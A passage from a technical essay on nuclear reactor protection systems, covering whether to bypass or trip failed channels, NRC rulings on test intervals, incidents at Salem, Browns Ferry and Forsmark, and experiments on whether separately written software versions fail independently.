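At Oconee, trip breaker failures account for most of the chance of a missed trip, so bypassing a channel does not visibly change it. At Davis-Besse, bypass triples the chance of a missed trip, but this adds only about 0.4 core melts per 100 million reactor-years. Tripping the channel instead adds about 16, through spurious trips.

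The rise in spurious trips from 0.29 to 0.73 a year has two sources, and half of it comes from handling errors. Technicians test the trip breakers and their logic one channel at a time, once a week, and each test puts a partial trip into the system. If the failed channel were left tripped, the test would complete the vote and shut down the reactor, so technicians have to switch that channel to bypass before each test and trip it again afterwards. Enzinna and colleagues assumed that spurious trips rise in proportion to this kind of handling, which raised the calculated rate from 0.29 to 0.50 a year.

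The remaining 0.23 comes from false signals in a single channel, which are harmless when the vote needs two. The four reactors with usable records, three at Oconee and one at Crystal River in Florida, had five such signals in about 22 reactor-years. Loose connections and power supply failures caused the four at Oconee, and a signal spike caused the one at Crystal River. With only five events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.54 a year. Even with false signals left out of the calculation, handling errors still add about 18 times as much risk at Davis-Besse as tripping the channel removes.

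### What the comparison assumes about shared faults

Testing in bypass has a net benefit unless it raises the chance of a missed trip by more than about 0.8 in a million. At that point, the extra missed trips would cancel the benefit of 0.44 fewer spurious trips a year. The increase at Davis-Besse was only 0.02 in a million. The increase at another plant depends mainly on how many measured quantities can reveal the same upset and how shared faults spread among the channels.

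If a plant relies on one quantity, measured by independent channels that each have a 0.00075 chance of failing to signal, bypassing one channel raises the chance of a missed trip by 1.7 in a million. That is twice the break-even figure, so by the owners' own weights, the plant would do better to trip a channel it could not repair than to bypass it. The risk is much lower if a second quantity would reveal the same upset and a trip signal for one quantity in one channel can combine with a signal for the other quantity in another channel, as in the Babcock & Wilcox design. A trip would then be missed only if all the instruments for both quantities failed in two of the three remaining channels, which has a chance of about one in a trillion if the failures are independent.

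Diversity thus removes nearly all the risk from independent faults and leaves the risk from shared faults. Enzinna and colleagues concluded that bypass had so little effect for this reason, since a fault that disables every channel blocks the trip whether or not one is in bypass.

A shared fault may disable only some of the channels. Suppose a technician miscalibrates two of the four in the same way. With all four in service, the two good channels can still trip the reactor. If one of the good channels is bypassed, only one is left and the system misses the trip. If that channel is placed in the tripped state instead, the system needs only one more vote, which the other good channel can supply. Bypass therefore increases the risk from faults that disable exactly two channels, and a model in which shared causes always disable all the channels omits that risk.

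A few such faults would be enough to change the result. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of hidden faults were shared by all channels, the chance of a missed trip from shared causes was 38 in a million. If faults in two of the three remaining channels were only 2 percent as likely as that, and affected every quantity that could reveal the upset, they would reach the break-even figure of 0.8 in a million. Operators rarely see such faults, so it is hard to tell from experience whether the true rate is above or below that figure.

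Estimates of the total chance of failure vary even more. The NRC's *Issue 120*, which evaluated how thoroughly older plants could test their protection systems at power, used an earlier risk assessment of Oconee. That assessment put the chance of a missed trip at 26 in a million, mostly from faults in testing and maintenance, while Enzinna and colleagues estimated 1 in a million. This difference need not affect the choice between bypass and trip, because most of the risk may be common to both. But it means the calculations are better suited to comparing two states of the same plant than to predicting how often its protection will fail.

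### How the dispute ended

The NRC staff objected partly because no regulator had ever reviewed the Babcock & Wilcox system as a three-channel system, so the agency could not approve running one that way without a time limit. The owners replied that theirs was a four-channel system with a bypass, and that regulators had accepted it as such. When applying for Arkansas Nuclear One's licence, the utility had told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor until 1975, that the three channels left during a bypass fully met the industry standard. The Commission approved the design, including its bypasses, in its June 1973 evaluation.

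The owners also argued that the 48-hour limit was based on another manufacturer's information about repair times, not on a risk calculation. For years the NRC had encouraged plants to justify their time limits with risk assessments, and both the owners' study and a review by the NRC's own contractor had supported a longer limit.

The NRC sided with the owners in July 1992 and approved indefinite bypass of one channel (West, 1994, *Amendment No. 185 to Facility Operating License No. NPF-3*). Davis-Besse adopted the rule in March 1994. Until then, its operators had to trip a failed channel within an hour. Under the new rule, they could either trip or bypass the channel and leave it that way indefinitely.

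The approval required each plant to confirm that regulators had originally accepted its system as a four-channel design with indefinite bypass, a condition that came from the staff's objection. Each plant also had to show that its instruments would not drift past their permitted limits over the longer test interval, because the owners' analysis had not dealt with drift sufficiently. Davis-Besse reviewed its records from January 1988 to July 1992 and found that a few functions needed adjustment.

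The staff still had reservations. West noted that the owners had not detailed how much reliability a plant loses when it goes from two-out-of-four to two-out-of-three voting. The owners' results include the threefold increase at Davis-Besse but do not break it down by cause. The staff expected plants to keep repairing bypassed channels as a high priority, although the new rule set no deadline.

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2004), which explains the standard rules for Babcock & Wilcox plants, still allows a plant to run indefinitely with one channel bypassed or tripped, and cites the owners' 1989 analysis as the basis. The time limit for the same reduced vote depends on who built the plant. It is normally 48 hours for Combustion Engineering plants and now up to 72 hours for Westinghouse plants.

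### Rules for taking a channel out of service

Criterion 21 of the US design criteria covers removal of a channel as well as single failures. Taking a channel out of service must not reduce the system below its required minimum redundancy, unless the plant can show acceptable reliability in some other way. That exception gives risk calculations their legal weight. Under Criterion 24, if a channel that also feeds the plant's control systems fails or is taken out of service, the remaining protection system must still meet all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

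IEEE 279, a standard for protection systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires plants to control who can bypass a protective function and to display any deliberate bypass continuously in the control room. Under NRC guidance, the display should be automatic if the plant expects to use the bypass more than once a year. When the NRC accepted WCAP-10271, it also prohibited plants from using temporary jumper wires or disconnected leads to bypass channels for routine tests.

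Many Westinghouse plants had no other way to bypass a channel for testing. *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2* (Miller, 1996) describes the permanent equipment that Comanche Peak, a two-unit plant in Texas, installed for this reason. To bypass a neutron flux channel, a technician turns a key on the panel from "normal" to "bypass enable". A light confirms that the panel has power, and the technician then bypasses the individual channel with a locking toggle switch. For pressure, level and other process channels, the switches are behind locked cabinet doors. The control room has four warning windows, one for each set of protection channels, so operators can see which set has a channel in bypass.

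The designers made the bypass relays require current to hold a channel out of service, so the channel returns to normal operation if the power fails. To check that the parts would last, the manufacturer put the switches and relay of the neutron flux panel through 300 cycles, equivalent to quarterly tests for 60 years plus a 25% margin.

According to Miller, the most serious single fault leaves a channel bypassed after the panel shows it back in service. A technician could then bypass a second channel without knowing that the first was still out. Miller considered this acceptable because status lights on the bistables and the panel would reveal the fault. In the process channels, however, one contact could also change state by itself and bypass a channel, and no one would notice until the next test, which may be three months away.

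The wiring at Comanche Peak does not prevent a double bypass, so the plant relies on procedures and on control over who holds the keys. Babcock & Wilcox wired contacts from the other three channels in series with each channel's bypass relay, so the relay cannot energize if another channel is already bypassed. Unlike key control, this interlock prevents a double bypass even when the person with the key makes a mistake.

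A double bypass would be worse for signals that have only three channels, which on the Comanche Peak equipment include high pressurizer water level and low coolant flow. Under the older practice, technicians had to trip the channel under test on such a signal. They may now bypass it, so a hidden fault in either of the other two channels can block the signal for the length of the test. With a second channel bypassed, the signal could not trip the reactor at all. Even a single bypass is considered acceptable because tests are short and other measured quantities would usually reveal the same upset, so the time limit is part of the safety case.

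### How the time limits grew

The NRC has since extended these limits twice. The first extension, in 1989, applied the 1985 changes to the safeguards actuation system, which starts emergency cooling and other equipment after an accident. In an average Westinghouse plant, this system has 58 instrument channels, 38 of them shared with reactor protection. *Waiver of CRGR Review of Topical Reports WCAP-10271 Supplement 2* (Sniezek, 1989) reports that the owners calculated a 2.4 percent rise in core-damage frequency, and that Brookhaven National Laboratory, which checked their work for the NRC, got 2.8 percent. The owners' figure was 3.3 percent with two-out-of-three logic instead of two-out-of-four.

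The NRC took 6 percent as the upper limit of the increase and accepted it as small compared with the uncertainty in the calculations. This argument is weak because it would excuse larger increases when the calculations are less certain. The agency also dropped its requirement that plants spread their channel tests evenly over the interval. It reasoned that instrument channels contribute little to the chance of failure and that ordinary schedules already space out the tests to some extent.

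The second extension, which the NRC approved in July 1998, rested on a new study, WCAP-14333.

| | Before 1985 | After WCAP-10271 | After WCAP-14333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between channel tests | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Longest bypass for a test | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Time before a failed channel must be tripped | 1 hour | 6 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to restore a solid-state logic train | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |

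For this study, the owners switched to a different plant model and revised how they modeled common-cause failures of instrument channels, partly to remove what they saw as unnecessary pessimism. They also assumed that a channel needs repair at power once every two years instead of once a year. Other assumptions made the result more cautious. For example, they assumed that each repair would take the full 72 hours, although a survey of plants showed that most take much less.

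The TSTF figures cover both reactor trip and safeguards signals. They show the change in core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years relative to pre-1985 practice, under which the total was about 570.

| | Two-out-of-four logic | Two-out-of-three logic |
|---|---|---|
| First set of changes | +9.4 | +12 |
| Both sets of changes | +13 | +18 |
| First set, counting fewer spurious trips | −5.5 | −3.4 |
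| Both sets, counting fewer spurious trips | −2.3 | +2.4 |

The changes reduce risk only if the calculation counts the spurious trips that plants avoid by testing less often. Even then, a plant with two-out-of-three logic ends up with slightly more risk than before 1985. A plant with two-out-of-four logic ends up with less, because the fourth channel makes up for the longer periods that channels are out of service.

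Avoiding spurious trips barely reduces the frequency of the worst accidents, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes early. For two-out-of-four logic, both sets of changes together raise the frequency of such releases by 0.86 per 10 million reactor-years, or 0.85 when the calculation counts the avoided trips. The difference is small because, in this model, a core melt that follows an ordinary trip very rarely leads to a large early release. The 1985 decision was justified by trading a few more missed trips for fewer spurious ones, and that justification holds for core melts but not for large releases.

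Whether the added risk is acceptable also depends on the starting point. NRC guidance allows an increase of up to 10 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. Before counting avoided trips, the second set of changes adds 3.5 with two-out-of-four logic and 6.1 with two-out-of-three, both within the limit. Measured in the same way from the practice before 1985, the increases are 13 and 18, which would both exceed it. A regulator that compares each extension only with the one before can approve a series of small increases that it might have refused as a single request.

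The study also shows that a time limit matters most for the logic trains. Each hour with one out of service adds about 20 times as much risk as an hour with a pressurizer pressure channel out, because the plant has only two trains.

In 2002, seventeen years after the NRC first accepted testing in bypass, most Westinghouse plants still lacked the equipment for it and tested their channels in the tripped state. Plants were also slow to adopt the time limits. Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut did not apply for the 1998 limits until May 2014, and the NRC later granted them. Vistra, which operates Davis-Besse, has applied to use risk-informed completion times there. These let a plant calculate some repair deadlines from its risk instead of using fixed ones.

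### Tests that leave the channel in service

All these time limits exist because a conventional test takes the channel out of the vote, while testing less often leaves hidden faults in place for longer. In the NRC's data on relays at Arkansas Nuclear One, the chance that a relay would fail on demand was 0.00072 with tests every six months and 0.0022 with tests every eighteen, a threefold rise that matches the formula rT/2. The agency considered requiring 42 older plants to test more of their relays at power, and estimated that this would prevent about one core melt per million reactor-years. It closed the issue in 1993 without new requirements, noting that extra tests also introduce human error and periods of reduced redundancy.

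Automatic testing could avoid much of this conflict. Digital protection systems in Korea already have automatic test functions, but operators must start the tests, and the channel generally goes into bypass while they run. *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic* (Jhee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the test into the processor that compares measurements with setpoints. The processor would start tests at fixed intervals, and the channel would stay in service during them.

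The method marks each test signal with an identifier. The processor generates a false measurement beyond the setpoint, passes it through the normal comparison and checks that the result is a trip signal. Because the result carries the identifier, the processor keeps it out of the two-out-of-four vote and sends only a pass or fail to the maintenance panel.

The study applies this to setpoints that move during operation, which technicians currently test by hand. One example is a trip on rising power, where the setpoint follows the measured power at a limited speed and the reactor trips if power climbs faster than the setpoint can. The test value is

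X_test = X + M × K,

where X is the current measurement, M is the distance from there to the setpoint, and K is a factor greater than one. If power is at 90 percent, the setpoint at 100 percent and K is 1.2, the processor tests the comparison with a value of 102 percent.

Jhee and colleagues simulated the test sequence and confirmed that it passed through every state and transition they had defined. A working version would still need a separate check of the sensor, because the false measurement enters after the sensor. The identifier would also become part of the safety function, because if a software fault attached it to a genuine call, the processor would withhold that call from the vote. Four channels running the same logic could all fail this way at once.

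## Incident reports: what voting did not prevent

Voting protects a reactor only if the channels measure the right thing and the equipment after the vote acts on the result. In three incidents at US plants in the 1980s, one of these conditions failed, and a fifth channel would not have helped in any of them. Spurious trips, the opposite error, have often occurred during channel tests. Incident reports describe in detail how such failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because missed trips are rare and plant staff do not always notice them.

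### Salem Unit 1, February 1983

On February 22, 1983, Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse plant in New Jersey, was at 20 percent power during startup. An electrical bus lost power while operators were switching it from the outside supply to the plant's own, and the feedwater controls failed with it. About 20 seconds later, the water level in the steam generators fell to the trip setpoint. The channels detected the low level and the logic sent a trip signal, but neither trip breaker opened.

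According to the NRC's event analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later because of the state of the plant. Nobody had noticed that the automatic trip had failed. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, adds that the operator pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to refit it before the switch would work. The crew then cleared the alarm panel without noting which signal should have tripped the reactor. Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and its staff took the event for a successful manual shutdown and restarted the reactor.

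Three days later, at 12 percent power, the water level reached the setpoint again and both breakers stayed closed. This time the reactor ran for 25 seconds before the manual trip. The operators spent that time checking the alarm against other instruments, partly because some of them distrusted the alarm panel. They took about 30 minutes to realize that the protection system had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the staff to reread the computer printout from February 22, which showed that both breakers had failed then too.

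Without the second failure, the plant's records would probably still list the first as a routine manual trip. Counts of missed trips may therefore be too low. Spurious trips are much harder to overlook because they stop the plant.

The fault was in the undervoltage attachment, the mechanism that unlatches a breaker when its current stops. The latch had stuck in both breakers. The NRC staff concluded that the main cause was wear, accelerated by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. Salem had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

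The plant had earlier warnings at Unit 2. A breaker failed a test there in August 1982, and one of the unit's two breakers stayed closed during a real trip on January 6, 1983. The other breaker opened and shut the reactor down, as the single-failure criterion requires. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Unit 1. But the work order classed the job as unrelated to safety, so quality inspectors did not review it, and the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. Both Unit 1 breakers opened correctly on February 20, two days before they failed.

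Testing may have contributed to the wear. Salem tested one breaker a month through the undervoltage attachment and operated the breakers every week through the shunt trip coil. The NRC staff listed operating the breakers more often than the designers intended among the possible causes. When the plant proposed to keep the weekly tests, the staff objected that they could cause further wear.

The manual trip worked because it also energized the shunt trip coil. At that time, automatic signals in Westinghouse plants reached only the undervoltage coil. NRC's *Issue 75* describes the changes that followed. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well, as Combustion Engineering plants already did. All plants had to test the two trip features separately and have a programme for finding the cause of an unscheduled shutdown before restarting.

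The NRC had already sent plants two bulletins and a circular about closely related breaker problems. It fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC later estimated that each of the two events had a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, assuming a one-in-ten chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand.

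### Browns Ferry Unit 3, June 1980

Browns Ferry Unit 3 is a boiling water reactor in Alabama. Water pressure drives its control rods into the core from below. On June 28, 1980, operators reduced power to about 35 percent and pressed the scram buttons as a normal step in a shutdown for repair. The rods on the west side of the core went in. NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 rods, all on the east side, stopped partway.

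Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traces the failure to the pipes that receive water from the rod drives. In a scram, valves admit high-pressure water below a piston in each drive and release the water above it into these pipes, which must start nearly empty. A full stroke pushes out about 0.75 gallons (2.8 litres) per rod. The pipes hold 3.3 gallons per rod, but leakage past the seals fills the remaining space within two minutes, so after each failed attempt the operators had to reset the scram and let the pipes drain before the rods could move again. It took four scrams over 14 minutes to insert all the rods.

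| Scram | Draining time beforehand | Estimated free space on the east side | Rods not fully in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, manual | Normal operation | 40 gallons | 76 |
| Second, manual | 93 seconds | 18 gallons | 59 |
| Third, manual | 53 seconds | 10 gallons | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | Longer | No estimate | 0 |

The east-side pipes should have had about 300 gallons of free space before the first scram. Lanik estimated the actual amount from how far the rods moved, and the timing of a water-level signal supported the estimate. After earlier scrams, water had taken 42 to 54 seconds to reach the level switches downstream. This time it took 19 seconds, which suggested that the pipes were already almost full.

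The plant's automatic protection against this hazard was a set of four float switches in a collecting tank, which were supposed to scram the reactor before water could build up in the pipes. But the tank was on the west side, connected to the east-side pipes by about 150 feet (46 metres) of narrow pipe that fell less than two feet in total. Water could drain out of the tank faster than it arrived, so the east-side pipes could fill while the tank stayed nearly empty and all four switches correctly registered a low level.

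More switches in the same tank would have given the same reading, so the remedy was to measure somewhere else. Browns Ferry installed instruments to continuously monitor the water level in the discharge pipes, according to NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17 Supplement No. 1* (1980). The vote had two weaknesses in this incident: the switches could not detect the hazard, and the rods could not insert as the scram signal required.

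Investigators never established why the water was there. They suspected a blockage in a vent or drain, which the pressure of the first scram or the later inspection could have cleared. Lanik also found that a single blockage on the west side could let water fill the pipes on both sides unnoticed and disable every rod. The NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to check the pipes for water within three days, and to perform one manual and one automatic scram within the next 20 days.

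### Westinghouse driver cards, 1989

In Westinghouse plants with solid-state logic, every automatic trip signal in a train passes through that train's single driver card. NRC's *Issue 115* describes five failures of these cards in the years before the 1989 incident. Technicians had accidentally short-circuited the breaker's undervoltage coil during maintenance or testing, which damaged the card's output transistor so that it could no longer switch off the current. The breaker would then have stayed closed regardless of the channels' trip signals.

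In 1985 Westinghouse recommended a new card with a fuse in its output. On this card, a short circuit blows the fuse, which cuts the current and opens the breaker. The change turns a hidden fault that could block a trip into an obvious one that causes a spurious trip. Basdekas, in *Regulatory Analysis for the Resolution of Generic Issue 115*, judged that the fuse would have prevented four of the five failures. In an informal survey, however, the NRC staff could confirm only that at least seven of 37 affected plants had installed the new cards or were switching to them. Most of the others had changed only their test procedures.

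In 1989 maintenance work disabled the cards in both trains of one plant while the reactor was shut down. Staff found the failures before the plant returned to power. Operators could still have tripped the reactor by hand, because the manual signal bypasses the cards. Eide and colleagues report that later changes to the cards and procedures made such damage less likely. In their calculations, though, the joint failure of both cards still accounts for almost half the chance of a missed automatic trip.

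The history of these cards also shows how hard it is to estimate a failure rate from a few incidents. Using standard failure rates, the NRC estimated the chance that both cards would fail from a shared cause at 0.7 in a million per demand. When it instead used the five known failures in an estimated 90 reactor-years, the figure rose about sixteenfold, to 11 in a million. On that basis, a second signal path made of relays would have prevented about 4.2 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. Three years later, Basdekas estimated that a similar relay path would prevent only 0.2 per million reactor-years.

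Experts disagreed even more before these incidents. In the 1970s, some estimated as many as one failure to scram per 1,000 reactor-years and others well under one per million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Salem and Browns Ferry showed that such failures happen, but three or four events with different causes could not establish how often. The two failures at Salem are not separate evidence, because the same stuck latches caused both.

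### Trips caused by testing

Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, counted 383 reactor trips in US event reports from January 2007 to July 2012. Maintenance or testing caused 45 of them, or about 12 percent. The protection system was the source of 16 trips, and 15 of those happened during maintenance or testing. In eight, a component failed while technicians were testing a channel in the tripped state.

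The share of 15 in 16 is probably too high for protection systems in general. Quinn and colleagues examined only the 96 trips that a better design or process might have prevented, and they used maintenance or testing as one criterion for choosing them. The eight trips with a tripped channel were about 2 percent of all 383 trips.

In 2009, technicians at Braidwood Unit 2, a Westinghouse plant in Illinois, were testing a pressurizer pressure channel, which required them to trip channel B of a signal that protects the core from overheating. While channel B was tripped, channel D of the same signal spiked briefly. The logic counted two votes out of four and shut the reactor down. The plant's investigators found no equipment failure or human error that could explain the spike. They named the design as the root cause of the shutdown because it puts a channel under test in the tripped state. If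 the technicians had been able to bypass channel B instead, the reactor would have kept running.

The false vote can also be there before the test begins. In 2010 technicians at Braidwood Unit 1 tripped a steam generator level channel for a test, and the turbine and reactor tripped at once. A failed logic card had already supplied half of the trip condition without anyone noticing. At River Bend, a boiling water reactor in Louisiana, wiring had overheated, probably because of a loose screw, and cut power to one of the two sets of coils that held back a group of control rods. A routine test in 2007 then released the other set, and the rods went in.

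Five of the 16 protection-system trips involved a hidden partial trip of this kind. The alarm that should reveal a tripped channel evidently does not cover every part of the circuit. Quinn and colleagues suggest indicating partial trips automatically, so that technicians can repair the fault before they test another channel.

Technicians can also cause both trip votes, typically by mistaking one component for another and working on two channels at once. In 2009, a technician at Duane Arnold, a boiling water reactor in Iowa, failed to close one instrument valve completely. The valve could disturb two channels that were separate in the logic, and both falsely registered a low water level, which shut down the reactor.

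At St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida, a 1998 procedure change weakened the protection against mistakes. It required technicians to hold down a button throughout a logic test, which kept the trip circuit ready to act the whole time. The plant's investigators identified the change as the root cause of a trip in 2011. Quinn and colleagues propose software that controls which channels technicians may take out of service. It would use interlocks to prevent work on two channels at once and would check for hidden faults before each test.

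### Forsmark 1, July 2006

A disturbance that reaches several channels can cause either error, depending on how the equipment behaves when it loses power. On July 25, 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard at Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, sent a voltage disturbance into the plant. KSU's *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, a Swedish background report, describes the disturbance as more severe than the electrical systems were designed to handle. Various components that the plant replaced in 2005 had also not been adequately tested.

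Forsmark 1 has four divisions of emergency power, each with a battery-backed supply meant to run without interruption. According to the European Nuclear Society, the converter that turns battery current into alternating current disconnected itself in two of them. The speed controls of the emergency diesel generators drew their power from the same supplies, so a fault in a battery system could also stop the diesel that backed it up. Two of the diesels did not start automatically. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that two of the four divisions had no power for about 22 minutes, until operators switched them over by hand.

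The reactor still shut down automatically. In a two-out-of-four system where channels vote "yes" when they lose power, losing power in two divisions supplies both votes needed for a shutdown. This may be what happened at Forsmark, but one turbine had also tripped before the scram, so real measurements may also have reached shutdown limits. If the channels without power had voted "no" instead, a shutdown would have required both remaining channels to work.

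Equipment that needs power to act has no such protection. The emergency cooling system pumped water into the reactor, but the control room lost many of its readings and the position of the control rods was unclear. The event report on the website of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre, rates the incident at level 2 on the seven-level international scale, instead of level 1, because one cause had disabled two of the four power supplies.

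Nobody fully explained why the other two supplies survived. In comments on the official account, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH) considered it unlikely that differences in the voltage reaching the four supplies were responsible. The plant therefore could not assume that a similar disturbance would spare two divisions again.

The Swedish regulator therefore set conditions for restarting Forsmark 1 and 2, and Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange, published them. The battery-backed network had to withstand larger voltage surges, and the diesels and control room displays needed secure power. The regulator also required that a similar fault not be able to disable several safety systems at once.

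### A separate way to shut down

In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule that addressed shared failures differently, by requiring a second shutdown system with different equipment in some plants. Basdekas explains that the rule required one in Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants but not in Westinghouse plants, where its benefits did not justify the cost. Westinghouse plants had to add separate equipment that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. This equipment limits the damage if the control rods stay out, but it does not stop the chain reaction. Dircks reports that at Salem, a turbine trip within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater would keep the coolant pressure within design limits even if the reactor kept running.

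At a 1983 advisory committee meeting on the lessons of Salem, W. Kerr asked how a separate shutdown system would fix the poor maintenance and management that the NRC's task force had blamed for the failure. His objection is reasonable, because the staff who neglected the breakers would also have maintained the second system. But the shunt coils were in the same neglected breakers and worked both times, so different equipment can work despite poor maintenance if it does not depend on the part that wears out.

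Basdekas compared six possible changes to Westinghouse plants, and the results give some idea of where different equipment helps most. The calculations assume that plants had already connected the automatic signal to the shunt coil and installed the separate turbine and feedwater equipment.

| Change | Core-damage accidents avoided per million reactor-years | Cost per plant |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card with a fuse | 0.1 | $50,000 |
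| Relay path alongside the driver card | 0.2 | $81,000 |
| Second voting system made of relays | 0.4 | $1,084,000 |
| Fuse that a trip signal blows deliberately, as an alternative to the breakers | 2.1 | $132,000 |
| Contactors in place of one trip breaker and its bypass breaker | 2.1 | $243,000 |
| Second shunt coil in place of the undervoltage coil | −0.9 | $201,000 |

The two most effective changes provide an alternative to the trip breakers. Each avoids about five times as many accidents as a second voting system, at a quarter of the cost or less. The last change would increase the risk because it would replace each breaker's two different coils with two of the same kind, adding a spare but removing diversity.

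The NRC did not require any of the six options. The deliberate fuse came closest to being required, at $981 per person-rem of radiation dose avoided, just under the agency's usual limit of $1,000. When Basdekas allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the average cost of every option rose well above that limit. The NRC had also noted that a second signal path might cause more spurious trips, which its first assessment left out.

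A second shutdown system helps only if it is separate from the part that fails. At Salem, a different device for cutting power to the rods would have worked. At Browns Ferry, a second set of electronics would have opened the same valves into the same full pipes, so the reactor needed a method that did not rely on those pipes. The NRC therefore told operators of similar plants that, if many rods stayed out, they were to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, which lowers the power, and insert the rods by other means. If the water level or the temperature of the containment's cooling pool then went out of limits, they were to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid into the reactor.

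## Experiments on whether separately built channels fail independently

Shared faults became harder to dismiss when protection systems went digital. Four bistables of the same design may wear out or drift at different times, but software doesn't wear out, and an error in it is present in every copy. If the error keeps the program from detecting some upset, four channels running it on the same readings will all fail to trip. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that such failures still look random in operation, because nobody can predict when the plant will produce the inputs that expose the error.

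Identical copies of software don't always fail together, because each channel has its own sensors and receives slightly different values. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82 percent of software failures. Ammann and Knight reran failed programs on slightly altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the time, which suggests that small differences between channels protect well against some faults and hardly at all against others.

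A more ambitious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams separately write programs from one specification and take a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Its early advocates expected separately written programs to contain different mistakes, so that the majority would nearly always be right.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 computer science students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program. It had to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult reference books but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random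 tests before entering the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, the last of which was the launch decision. A program failed a test if any of its results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

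The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, close to the 0.00075 used for a channel in the earlier examples. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

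One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching does not explain them.

The published counts are detailed enough to calculate how well voting would have worked. The figures below are averages over every possible group of three or four programs, with each failure counted as a missed call.

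| | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 700 | 700 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 37 | 1.1 |
| Two-out-of-four vote | 4.1 | 0.0006 |

Three programs voting together still failed only about one nineteenth as often as a single program, and adding a fourth cut the failure rate by another factor of nine. If the failures had been independent, the fourth program would have cut the rate more than a thousandfold. Bypassing one of four such channels would therefore make a missed trip nine times as likely. This is much smaller than the thousandfold increase calculated for independent channels, but only because four such channels already miss far more trips than four independent ones would.

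These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. A plant has one set of channels, so a good average does not guarantee that its set is good.

Most of the faults were subtle. The specification required programs to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. That mistake made the programs fail together only eight times. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

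### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. In their own study, six teams worked from a 64-page specification under stricter rules. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one pair of identical faults.

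Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. The longer specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less freedom to differ. As for quality, programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27 percent of inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs may have been chosen for difficulty.

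Another objection was that a vote produces a wrong answer only if a majority makes the same mistake. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot find a majority has also failed, and that a recount of the votes on each of the 241 results gave the same figures. The objection does not apply to a reactor trip, because each channel can only vote yes or no, so any two channels that wrongly vote "no" give the same wrong answer.

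The strongest reply was a second experiment, in which a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, including one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. Students at four universities had written the programs using methods close to those of the UCLA study. The group again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average failure rate was 0.6 percent for single programs and 0.02 percent for groups of three, a thirtyfold improvement. Both experiments used students and small programs, so the size of the improvement may not be the same in industry. The finding that failures coincide more often than expected by chance is better supported.

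### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen even if the authors never influenced each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. For any given input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But the input also varies, and averaging over all inputs gives

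P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

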